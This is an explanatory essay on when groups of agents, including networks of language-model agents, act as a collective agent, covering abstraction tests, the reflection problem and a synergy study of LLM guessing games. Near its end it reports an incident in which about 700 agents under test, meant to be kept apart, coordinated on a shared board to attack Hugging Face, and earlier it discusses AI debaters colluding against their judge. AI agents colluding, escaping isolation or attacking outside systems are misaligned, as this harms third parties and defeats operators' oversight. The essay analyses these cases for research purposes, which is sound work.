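Engineers often build a reinforcement-learning system from two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's goal is to match its rating of the chosen action to the reward that follows. The system as a whole seems to be trying to get as much reward as possible, although neither part is.

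Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a system that acts only once. The actor takes action 0 or action 1, which leads to state 0 or state 1, and the state determines the chance of a reward. Suppose that chance is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1:

| Action | Chance of reaching state 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 |

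An accurate critic rates action 0 at 0.41 and action 1 at 0.76, so the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two actions' chances of reaching state 1, the ratings also swap and the actor takes action 0. The simpler model has a single agent and no critic. The agent calculates the expected rewards and takes the better action, so it also chooses action 1 before the swap and action 0 afterwards.

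Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the models agree whatever the four probabilities are. Both models specify action 1 when the two actions are equally good, because without a common rule for ties they could disagree. The simpler model is a strong mechanised abstraction, so the actor and critic together form a collective agent that pursues reward, a goal that neither of them has alone.

This resolves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues described. In 2019 Paul Christiano pointed out to them that an apparently reasonable diagram of such a system can have the critic as its only agent. A standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which seems wrong. Kenton and colleagues' own procedure finds two agents, but it doesn't locate the incentive in the actor. If the experimenter swaps the chances and freezes the critic's ratings, the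 actor keeps taking action 1, although that action's expected reward is now only 0.41. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser, single-agent diagram in which the incentive reappears. They didn't explain why that diagram was legitimate, but the abstraction proof does.

The result depends on the critic rating both actions correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues' equations guarantee this, but the critic's stated goal does not, because it concerns only the action that the actor takes. Suppose action 1 is better, but the critic rates it at 0.1 while correctly rating action 0 at 0.41. The actor takes action 0, so the error about action 1 never affects how well the critic meets its goal. Neither the actor nor the critic could do better by changing alone, yet together they miss the better action. Engineers reduce this risk by making the actor try a variety of actions during training.

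The simpler model also cannot predict the effects of tampering with the critic, because it omits the critic. An operator who wanted to redirect the system by changing the critic's ratings would need the detailed model.

### When a shared goal is not enough

Two agents can want exactly the same thing without forming a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ.

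If both agents choose 1, neither has a reason to switch. The same is true if both choose 0, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Two best responders therefore have two equilibria. A single agent choosing for both would always choose 1 and 1. The single-agent model is not an abstraction of the pair, because it rules out an outcome that the two-agent model allows, in which both choose 0.

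The two models match if the agents reason differently. A first mover chooses as if the other agent will respond to its choice in whatever way suits that agent best. In symbols, with u as the shared payoff and d₁ and d₂ as the two choices:

- A best responder takes d₂ as given and picks the d₁ that maximises u(d₁, d₂).
- A first mover picks the d₁ that maximises the largest value of u(d₁, d₂) over all d₂.

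Each agent reasons as if it moves first, although neither does. It expects the other to match its choice, so it expects a payoff of 1 from choosing 0 and 2 from choosing 1. Both therefore choose 1. To reason this way, each has to know that the other is an agent and what it wants. Whether the pair is a collective agent therefore depends on how its members think about each other, even if their goals and options stay the same.

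First-mover reasoning leaves some difficulties. If both matching choices had a payoff of 2, each agent would be indifferent between them, and one might pick 0 while the other picked 1. They would need a shared way to break the tie. And if somebody forced agent 2 to choose 0, agent 1 would still choose 1, because it assumes that agent 2 will adapt, and both would get nothing. A best responder would switch to 0 and get 1. The abstraction doesn't cover this case, because it translates only interventions that set both agents' choices. An operator who planned to disable one member of a group would therefore learn little from knowing that the group had passed the test.

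Kenton and colleagues' procedure has the opposite problem with shared goals. They consider a robot that helps a human and has the same utility as the human, though only the human knows the human's preferences. The procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues hope to correct. On Jørgensen and colleagues' approach, the human and robot could be two agents and also form one collective agent, but only if they coordinate well enough.

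This is much harder in some games. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents each choose "query" or "local". Each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both choose local. If only one queries, it loses 0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both agents do better when they query together, but an agent should query only if it thinks the other is more than 90% likely to do so. In Jørgensen and colleagues' game, the equivalent threshold for choosing 1 is one-third. First movers would succeed in both games.

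We can't assume that language-model agents are first movers, or even best responders. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these agents could reason about their own interests on several benchmarks but failed to coordinate in ways that would have let them benefit from it.

### Countries as agents

An approximate version of the test can measure how nearly a group behaves like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen has the utility

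U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes each further unit less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from the total. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen.

The simpler model replaces all of a country's citizens with one agent that has the same kind of utility, with numbers A, B and D of its own. In equilibrium that agent chooses

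q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The interventions reduce a, the benefit that citizens get from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to act as ω, translating the changes to all 1,000 citizens into a new value of A/B for each country. They then tested its predictions on 500 new interventions. For comparison, a baseline always predicted the pollution levels that held before any intervention. The table gives the average size of the errors, added up over the five countries:

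| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | The preferences of one randomly drawn citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

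The success with VCG was expected because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a formula of the same form. Under this rule, each country is therefore exactly the kind of agent that the simpler model describes, and the remaining error comes from fitting the network. No such proof exists for median voting, so its low error is more informative.

With a random dictator, the model did about 9% worse than a baseline that ignored the interventions. This doesn't show that the countries had stopped acting like agents, because once a dictator is drawn, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility. The fitted model did badly because it makes only one prediction for each intervention, while the resulting pollution level can vary widely with the choice of dictator. The baseline's error of 4.645, nearly four times its error under the other rules, also suggests that most of the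 variation came from the draw.

The result does show that one fixed set of preferences per country poorly predicts what the country will do on a particular occasion. A fairer test of agency would include the dictator's identity in the model's inputs, or have the model predict the full distribution of outcomes.

The good result for median voting is also weaker evidence than it looks. The network could use the changes to every citizen in all five countries when it set a single country's A/B. With that much freedom, it could in principle reproduce any pollution levels that the interventions determine, by setting

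A/B = 2q + 2(D/B)Q

For example, suppose that D/B is 0.5 in each of two countries, which pollute 2 and 1, for a total of 3. Setting A/B to 7 and 5 reproduces those levels, since 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. Any other pair of levels could also be matched by choosing suitable values of A/B. The low error therefore shows that pollution depended on the interventions in a way that the network could learn. A network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done as well, but Jørgensen and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

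A more demanding test would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens, then change preferences in one country and check whether the others respond as the formula predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues used interventions of this sort to estimate D/B, but they don't report how closely the countries with median voting followed the formula.

Even so, a five-agent model could be useful when a 1,000-agent model is too slow to run or nobody knows how the citizens decide. Researchers could use it to study how one country would react to another's new policy without first specifying what every citizen wants.

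### Members that never adapt

Somebody who has to keep a group of AI systems safe would like to know in advance that they can't form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind, which they number Proposition 16. A group-level decision is not made by a non-trivial agent if:

- The simpler model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one.
- The members behind the decision have independent mechanisms, meaning that each one's policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
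- The map τ is injective for whatever the decision depends on, meaning that it never gives two different situations the same description.

Because the abstraction is strong, every context the group might face corresponds to something that could happen among its members. The members' policies are fixed, so they respond to a given situation in the same way in every context. The summary keeps every situation distinct, so the group's response to each situation is also the same in every context. The group's policy therefore never changes. A non-trivial agent's policy must change at least once, so the group isn't a non-trivial agent.

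The requirement about τ matters because a careless summary can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a vending machine charges 12 on Saturdays and 7 on Sundays, and an analyst records only whether it was the weekend. If a town moves its festival from Saturday to Sunday, most weekend sales will move to Sunday too. The analyst will see the usual weekend price fall from 12 to 7, and the machine will appear to have adapted to the change.

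This limits what we can conclude about language-model agents. Once training stops, an agent's whole rule for responding to what it reads is fixed, so a group of such agents could meet the independent-mechanisms requirement. But a group-level model nearly always summarises what the agents read. In the naming game, Llama-3.1 agents that had met each of two names once chose differently depending on which name they had met first. A model that recorded only how often they had met each name would treat those histories as the same, and the proposition would no longer apply to it.

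Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and so became a collective agent with a goal other than helping the judge find the truth. The proposition can't rule this out while the debaters are still learning from each other, because their policies aren't fixed.

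The proposition also does not imply that members who do adapt will form an agent. Both players in the shared-payoff game adapt to each other, but they still fail the test when they play best responses. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example and hope for a fuller theory of when collective agency appears.

### Learning and equilibrium

The test compares equilibria, so it doesn't matter how the agents reached them. But some agents never reach one. Suppose two AI sellers can each charge 10 or 12. The first wants to match the second's price, but the second wants their prices to differ. Whatever they charge, one of them will want to change. If they can't randomise, the detailed model has no equilibrium to compare with the simpler model's. Even when an equilibrium exists, the strategies of agents that learn at the same time can cycle around it. Jørgensen and colleagues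 acknowledge that their models don't capture such cycles, or anything else about how learning unfolds.

The framework can allow for imperfect agents. For example, a rationality relation could accept any policy that comes within a small margin of the best one. Jørgensen and colleagues also suggest treating each trained policy as a single move in a simpler game, so that researchers could study systems too large to model in full.

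### The choice of goals, maps and mechanisms

Jørgensen and colleagues put no general restrictions on how ω translates interventions, because they think suitable restrictions depend on the context. They also let the modeller choose the goal. A modeller who uses both freedoms can make a competition count as a collective agent.

The two laboratories each earn more by cutting their tests. Suppose the only interventions considered are no fine and a fine of 15 for each laboratory that cuts. Both laboratories cut without the fine and test fully with it. A single agent that controlled both laboratories, gained 8 for each one that cut, and paid any fines would do the same. The pair therefore passes the formal test as a collective agent that wants shorter tests for their own sake, although neither laboratory does.

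A fine of 5 reveals the mistake. If its rival tests fully, a laboratory earns 30 by testing and 26 by cutting, so it tests. If its rival cuts, it earns 10 by testing and 15 by cutting, so it cuts. The laboratories therefore have two equilibria, but the imaginary agent would always cut, because it still gains 3 for each laboratory that does. How well a claim of collective agency is supported therefore depends on the range of interventions it has been tested against.

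The framework also inherits a problem from Kenton and colleagues. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent only in the version with them. This could easily matter for AI agents, because a researcher might treat the notes an agent keeps between tasks either as part of its policy or as something it reads. Rewriting the notes would change the agent's policy under the first description but not under the second.

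### Behaviour as the only criterion

Jørgensen and colleagues call their approach "black-box" and don't claim that behaviour is all there is to agency. List and Pettit require more, since their group agents must have states that represent facts and goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this richer idea when it suggests that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, by design or through market dynamics. A group could pass Jørgensen and colleagues' test without having such states, so passing doesn't show that it is a group agent in List and Pettit's sense.

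The same behaviour can also fit several goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an AI system with a harmful goal may behave well because good behaviour helps it reach that goal. Similarly, a collective agent that appeared to serve its operators under every intervention they tried might pursue a different goal under one they hadn't thought of.

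*Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that language-model agents interact in natural language, which makes their collective dynamics easier to observe. If the agents on the wiki had discussed a common plan, their messages would have provided evidence of a shared goal, which adoption rates couldn't do. This evidence would not have been conclusive, because what an agent writes may not reflect what determines its choices.

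Jørgensen and colleagues describe how researchers might apply the test to networks of language-model agents, but they ran no experiments on them. They presented the paper at a conference in April 2026, and nobody appears to have published a reply or an application since. Applying the test to these networks would be difficult because researchers would have to work out what behavior the agents would settle into under each intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues could calculate this from the citizens' utilities in the voting simulation, but nobody can write down a comparable formula for a language model.

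## Telling group influence from likeness among AI agents

Nobody has yet run the abstraction test on a network of language models, but researchers can study the easier question of why the members of such a network behave alike. Suppose ten AI agents review a laboratory's safety report and all approve it. The unanimous vote could have different causes. The agents may be copies of one model with the same blind spot. One agent may have approved the report first, and the others may have read its verdict. Or the ten may work as a committee, in which one agent checks the figures, another checks the methods and the rest rely on those two.

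### The reflection problem

Economists have the same difficulty with people. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether a researcher who sees only how people behave can tell if a group's average behaviour influences its members, and named this the reflection problem. In a lecture, Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compared it to watching a person and his mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell by watching whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

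Economists who follow Manski separate three reasons why pupils at one school might drop out at similar rates:

- **Endogenous effects:** a pupil is more likely to drop out because more of her schoolmates do.
- **Contextual effects:** she is more likely to drop out because of what her schoolmates are like, such as how poor their families are, whatever they themselves decide.
- **Correlated effects:** she and her schoolmates have the same teachers or similar backgrounds, and they don't influence one another.

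All three effects can occur among the ten reviewers. An agent may approve the report because it has read other approvals, which is an endogenous effect. Regardless of the other reviewers' conclusions, it may approve because it has learned that they are expert models, which is a contextual effect. Or the agents may share a prompt, a task or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which would produce a correlated effect. A committee doesn't need its own category, because it works through its members' influence on one another. But the members do different jobs, so they needn't behave alike.

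The difference matters for repairing the group. If a developer corrects the blind spot in three of the ten agents and the agents influence one another, some of the other seven may change their verdicts too. If the agents only share weights, the other seven will keep approving.

A working version of the article, Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows algebraically why more data may not help. Applied to AI agents, the argument runs as follows. Suppose the number of words y that an agent writes depends on the average ȳ in its group and on the number z that its prompt asks for:

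y = βȳ + γz

Here β is the strength of the group's influence and γ the strength of the prompt's. If everyone in a group has the same prompt, they all write the same amount, so y equals ȳ and

y = γz/(1 − β)

Suppose that groups whose prompts ask for 100, 200 and 300 words write exactly that many. The results would be the same whether the agents obey the prompt and ignore one another (β = 0, γ = 1), give the group and the prompt equal weight (β = 0.5, γ = 0.5), or mostly follow the group (β = 0.9, γ = 0.1). Adding more groups of the same kind, however many, would not show which is true.

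Giving one agent a different prompt would help separate group influence from likeness. Suppose an agent prompted to write 300 words joins a large group whose other members are prompted to write 100. It will write 300 words if it ignores the others, and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 200 if it gives equal weight to their average and its own prompt. Assigning prompts at random to large groups wouldn't help, because every group would have about the same average, leaving too little variation to measure the average's effect. Manski concludes that the traits that define the groups and the traits that directly affect behaviour must be "moderately" related.

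Contextual effects are still possible. If the agents can read one another's prompts, the newcomer may write 200 words because the others' prompts ask for 100, not because the others wrote 100. To tell which, a researcher has to change what the others wrote and leave their prompts alone. Economists can rarely do this. *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (2025) explains that they usually need an instrument, something that changes the peers' behaviour and affects the person only through that behaviour. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) restates the problem for responses of any shape, not just linear ones, and still requires variation from outside the group. An experimenter with AI agents can create that variation by rewriting a message.

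The problem is worse when nobody knows who is influencing whom. If a researcher sorts people into groups by any rule and plots each person's behaviour against the group's average, the best-fitting line has a slope of one, because the average is made up of the members' own behaviour. Manski proves that a researcher who doesn't know how people form their reference groups can't infer those groups from behaviour, and can't establish that any influence exists. Records of what each AI agent read would remove this part of the problem.

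De Marzo and colleagues compared each newcomer's choice of coined term only with earlier uses, so the close match between the wiki agents' choices and the terms' shares isn't an artifact of arithmetic. But the same match could arise without any copying if different pages attracted agents with different leanings. Suppose agents write R4 nine times in ten on half the pages and one time in ten on the other half. On a long page of the first kind, the share of R4 will be about 0.9, and so will the next agent's chance of writing it. Copying is still the more likely explanation for a coined term, since it is hard to see why unconnected agents would keep inventing one label on one page and a different label on the next.

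### Three interventions

An experimenter can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Why the agents might act as they do | Intervention | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They share weights | Swap in a different model for some of the agents, and leave prompts and messages as they were | The replacements behave differently from the originals |
| They influence one another | Cut the channel between them, or rewrite what passes through it | They become less alike, or follow the rewritten messages |
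| They are organised to achieve something together | Change what the group gains from its joint action, and leave each member's own reward as it was | They change who does what |

A shared prompt or task calls for the same treatment as shared weights, with the prompt or the task replaced instead of the model.

A model from another company may not be different enough for the swap to work. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong agreed on the wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. So AI reviewers from two companies could both approve a faulty report without either having influenced the other. The institute, an Australian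 research organisation, recommends including other kinds of checks, such as human review or rule-based checks.

Cutting communication between agents can remove useful information as well as influence. If reviewers tell one another which pages contain suspicious figures, stopping them will make each one worse at the job, and their verdicts may diverge for that reason. Changing one reviewer's verdict and seeing which others change theirs is a cleaner test of influence. Agents that still agree after communication is cut may also be coordinating. Two copies of a model that separately try to name the same city could both say Paris because each can predict the other's answer.

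What the group gains is the hardest thing to change, because members usually share in the gain. Suppose each reviewer earns points for faults it finds in its own chapter, and the experimenter announces that the release now depends mainly on the chapter about testing. If the reviewers leave their own chapters to help with that one, something besides points is motivating them, but it could still be a wish that each of them has separately. To show that the group has a goal, the experimenter would also have to predict the new division of work by treating the group as one agent.

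### A guessing game without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for structure in groups of AI agents that likeness alone would not produce. In each round of a guessing game, ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many others are playing.

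Ten identical agents do badly at this game. If the target is 234 and they all guess 23, their total of 230 is too low. If they all move to 24, their total of 240 is too high. They will go back and forth until some stay at 23 while others move, since six guesses of 23 and four of 24 make 234. In earlier experiments by other researchers, groups of people reliably solved the game by settling into different roles.

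Riedl first ran 7,150 trial games with groups of 3 to 15 copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Each additional member lowered the odds of winning by about 8%. Increasing the randomness of the agents' answers from the lowest setting to the highest raised the odds by about half, presumably because randomness makes copies behave less alike.

The main experiment used groups of ten and three prompts, with 200 groups for each:

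- **Plain:** the prompt tells the agent to guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback leaves open.
- **Persona:** the prompt adds an invented character, for example a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computers and likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** the prompt keeps the character and asks the agent, as a secondary approach, to consider what others might guess and to complement them. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what others think.)

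Groups won about equally often under all three prompts, so any difference between them has to lie in how they played.

### What synergy measures

To compare how the groups played, Riedl used partial information decomposition, a way of sorting information by who holds it. Suppose two agents each guess 0 or 1, and someone who knows their guesses wants to predict something else. The table gives the information in bits:

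| What to predict | From agent 1's guess | From agent 2's guess | From both guesses | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the total is odd, when each agent tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Agent 1's guess, when agent 2 copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Agent 1's guess, when agent 2 tosses its own coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to agent 1 |

Synergy is information that two agents provide together but neither provides alone. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose it as a general standard, by which a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the task's outcome.

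Riedl calculated two main scores. The pair score measures how much synergy two agents' guesses contain about their next two guesses, and Riedl took the median over all 45 pairs in a group. The whole-group score is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, V is the amount by which the group missed the target, and Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target. The score is positive when the group's error says more about its next error than the members' separate guesses do when added up. If V were simply whether the total is odd, and it stayed the same from round to round, S would be 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for two agents whose guesses are independent. If the two always made the same guess, V were that guess and it never changed during a game, S would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 across many games. Copying therefore lowers the score, and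 can hide synergy that is also present.

Neither score shows on its own that the agents interact. For example, if two agents know nothing of each other and each repeats its previous guess nine times out of ten, their total stays odd or stays even 82% of the time. Knowing which it is now therefore gives 0.32 bits of information about which it will be next round. Neither agent's guess alone gives any, so the whole-group score is 0.32. The pair score is higher, at 0.53. Each agent's guess gives 0.53 bits about the next pair of guesses. Both formulas that Riedl uses for redundancy treat these equal amounts as the same information, although one is about agent 1 and the other about agent 2, so they count the remaining 0.53 bits as synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that one of these formulas may be unsuitable for many kinds of data, and that no formula is best for every purpose.

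### The shuffled controls

Riedl therefore compared each group's scores with scores from shuffled copies of its own record. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round. This keeps the round's total the same but removes any consistent role an agent had, such as always guessing low. Another kind reorders the rounds, which breaks the link between one round and the next.

To rule out cases like the two unconnected agents, a control should shift each agent's sequence relative to the others while keeping the sequence itself intact. Riedl's main text describes shifts of this kind, but the appendix describes moving two-round blocks for all the agents at once, which breaks up each agent's private habits as well as any coordination. Under that version, the shuffled record of the two unconnected agents would have a pair score of about 0.14, and the other 0.39 bits would look like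 synergy between them.

A stricter control simulates a group whose members mechanically guess midpoints, then removes the behavior that group would have shown from the real data. This takes out much of the pattern that comes from everyone following the same feedback. With guesses sorted into three bins, only the theory-of-mind groups still had significant pair synergy (p = 0.025, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect). They were also the only groups to pass on the whole-group score when Riedl used just the first ten rounds (p = 0.028). These results are the study's best evidence for coordination beyond shared feedback, but they are modest given how many tests Riedl ran. When he removed only a straight-line trend from the three-bin data, only the other groups passed.

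### Results by prompt and by model

In the main analysis of GPT-4.1, the whole-group score exceeded its control under all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. The pair score for synergy was significant in 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups, but only 18% of theory-of-mind groups, whose prompt told agents to complement one another.

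On a different measure, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups. But the best pair of the three predicted it about as well. Riedl infers that the agents were aligning with the common feedback, not fitting together in more complicated ways, and compares this to physical systems in which each particle responds to the average of all the rest.

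The agents certainly influenced one another to some degree, because one agent's guess can change everyone's feedback from "too low" to "too high". They also all had the same instructions, which are another possible source of their alignment. Riedl could have measured how much came from each source by giving some agents feedback from another group's game, but the study doesn't include that test.

Lasting differences between agents were more common when Riedl assigned them personas, and more common still with the theory-of-mind prompt. The personas must account for some of this, though it didn't seem to matter which ones a group had or how varied they were.

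Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would win. Groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions. Riedl also estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised the chance of winning by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the margin of error just reaches zero.

Four other models played the same game. The table lists the prompts under which each score was significantly above its control:

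| Model | Games won (plain, persona, theory of mind) | Pair score | Whole-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No significant difference | Plain, persona | All three |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | Persona | Plain |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | Persona | All three |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | Plain, theory of mind | Persona, theory of mind |
| Qwen3 | 51%, 71%, 58% | All three | Persona, theory of mind |

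Riedl concludes that the capacity for synergy is robust in the more capable models. That is a fair description of the scores, but no prompt passes both tests in every model. Differences between agents are also not enough for a group to win. The small Llama model's agents differed measurably in at least 80% of groups under every prompt, and those groups nearly always lost.

Qwen3's strong results need particular caution. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it often got stuck trying to decide what the other agents were doing. In one typical case, an agent reasoned that no whole number could be right because 8 had been too low and 9 too high, overlooking that the others' guesses were changing too. Riedl solved this by adding a line to the prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once. But agents that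 repeat their guesses can raise both scores without coordinating, as the two unconnected agents do, so the added line may explain part of Qwen3's synergy.

### Synergy without agency

Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition into these results. Synergy describes how the parts of a system relate to the whole, and similar structure appears in very simple systems, including models of how a disease or a fashion spreads. Even the two unconnected agents have synergy, though they don't form a group.

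A group can also be an agent with hardly any synergy. If nine agents copied every guess of a tenth, and the tenth changed its strategy whenever a different one would win, the ten would adapt as a unit. But anyone who knew one guess would know them all, so the information in their guesses would be redundant.

Agency depends on how a group responds when its actions have different consequences. Riedl randomised the prompts but didn't vary what the group stood to gain, so the experiment can show that instructions change how agents coordinate, but not that a group would have reorganised for a different reward. Every agent also had the same aim as the group, so the experiment can't distinguish a group goal from ten identical individual goals.

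Riedl and Rosas's 2026 paper repeats these findings without adding new games, but it describes a stricter test done inside single language models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy between attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Disabling synergistic heads reduced performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. A similar experiment on a team of agents could remove members with high pair scores in some games and members with low pair scores in others. This would show whether synergy helps the team perform, but not whether the team has a goal.

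Synergy is only one of several proposed statistical signs of a collective agent. In *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, Hallgren (2025) compares it with three others, including causal emergence and a test for a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings. Cells, organs, people and nations all pass the boundary test. Hallgren asks whether the four signs would identify the same agents but does not settle the question. No study yet seems to have measured a goal held by a population of AI agents.

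### The attack on Hugging Face

The sentence "A swarm of AI agents attacked a company" can now be tested against a real case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The figures are approximate because the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

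The agents divided the work. One set up the board, and an agent that arrived later became the first agent's designated successor. The successor handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Wijk and colleagues also describe recruiters, which persuaded other agents to take on work for the group. They report that agents used shared terms such as HOLD and VETO to manage common resources. The system didn't always work, and some agents came into conflict. Another agent became an important coordinator during the attack itself.

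Nobody has reported an experiment that separates the possible explanations, so we can only infer what these facts show about the group. They strongly support the claim that agents influenced one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, but that figure alone doesn't establish influence because of the reflection problem: the agents ran on a few related models and had similar tasks. Likeness could explain why so many were willing, but it can't easily explain why an agent took on the specific job that another agent's message had given it.

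Some evidence suggests that roles outlasted the agents that held them. Coordination passed from the board's founder to a successor, and the group carried on. But on 12 July many runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity fell sharply. The investigators attribute the drop partly to a lack of useful results. Many ordinary members disappeared along with the coordinators, so nobody can tell whether the remaining agents would have replaced the coordinators if only the coordinators had gone. An experimenter could test this on a harmless task by ending only the coordinators' runs.

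The claim that the group held one goal has the least support. Each agent could expect to benefit from what the others learned, so hundreds of agents could have cooperated while each pursued its own success. Some recruits did accept work that put their own tasks at risk, which is harder to explain by self-interest. But recruiters often looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had a general inclination to help their peers. Many agents with that inclination could produce the same behaviour as a group with a single goal.

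An experiment could help distinguish group influence from likeness by changing what the group stands to gain in a harmless task while keeping each agent's own reward the same. Nobody has reported trying this with these agents.

The evidence so far supports reporting that about 700 agents took part in an attack and that some organised others. "A swarm attacked Hugging Face" is acceptable shorthand for this, but "The swarm wanted to break into Hugging Face" is not, because it attributes to the group a goal that may have belonged only to its members. Wijk and colleagues also use the shorthand, sometimes putting "board" and "collective" in quotation marks.

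## How to state and test a claim about a collective cause

Anyone who wants to correct a sentence like "The swarm wanted to break into Hugging Face" can take seven steps:

1. Say who belongs to the group, who doesn't, and over what period.
2. Choose a group-level variable that an outsider could measure without knowing what the group wants. "How many rivals are within a month of a release" qualifies. "How badly the market wants speed" doesn't.
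3. Say what would change the variable, and check whether it matters which members change. If it does, the manipulation is ambiguous, as it was with total cholesterol, and the claim needs a different variable.
4. Trace how the variable reaches the members, through what they perceive or what they stand to gain.
5. List the other explanations that fit the same records, including the possibility that the members are merely alike, and say what would rule each one out.
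6. Call the group an agent only if doing so predicts how it would respond if its actions had different consequences.
7. State the range of changes over which the claim should hold, and how large an error it allows.

A sentence that gets through these steps is testable, but it may still be false.

### The market and the laboratory

"The market made the laboratory shorten its testing" can become a good causal claim. The speaker first has to say who they mean by the market, since it includes customers, investors and suppliers as well as rivals. They might mean the five companies that sell competing models, during the six months before the laboratory's release. The variable is then how many of the five are within a month of their own release. A data centre fire or a regulator who staggered release dates could change that number. It affects the laboratory director's decision through public announcements,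 which lead her to expect that customers will go to whoever releases first.

If three of the five rivals are close to a release, they could be any of ten sets of three. The number of rivals close to a release is the right variable if the director would cut the tests by about the same amount for each set. If she watches only the largest rival, the claim should name that company instead of "the market".

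A faster testing tool or a smaller budget could also explain the shorter tests. Or the rivals may have been reacting to this laboratory, hurrying because they had heard it was nearly ready. Dates would help decide. If the director cut the tests before she knew the rivals' plans, those plans weren't the reason.

The rewritten claim, with invented numbers, is: "The laboratory would have tested for about four weeks longer if fewer than three of its five main rivals had been within a month of a release. This estimate could be off by a week either way, and it doesn't apply to a year in which all five stop releasing models." The claim doesn't assume that the market wants anything, and it leaves open whether the director is to blame.

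### The culture and the objections

The claim "The laboratory's culture silences objections" needs a more precise variable than "culture", which could mean what the staff privately think, what they believe their colleagues approve of, or what happens to people who object. Staff who all privately welcome objections could still keep silent if each person thinks the others don't welcome them.

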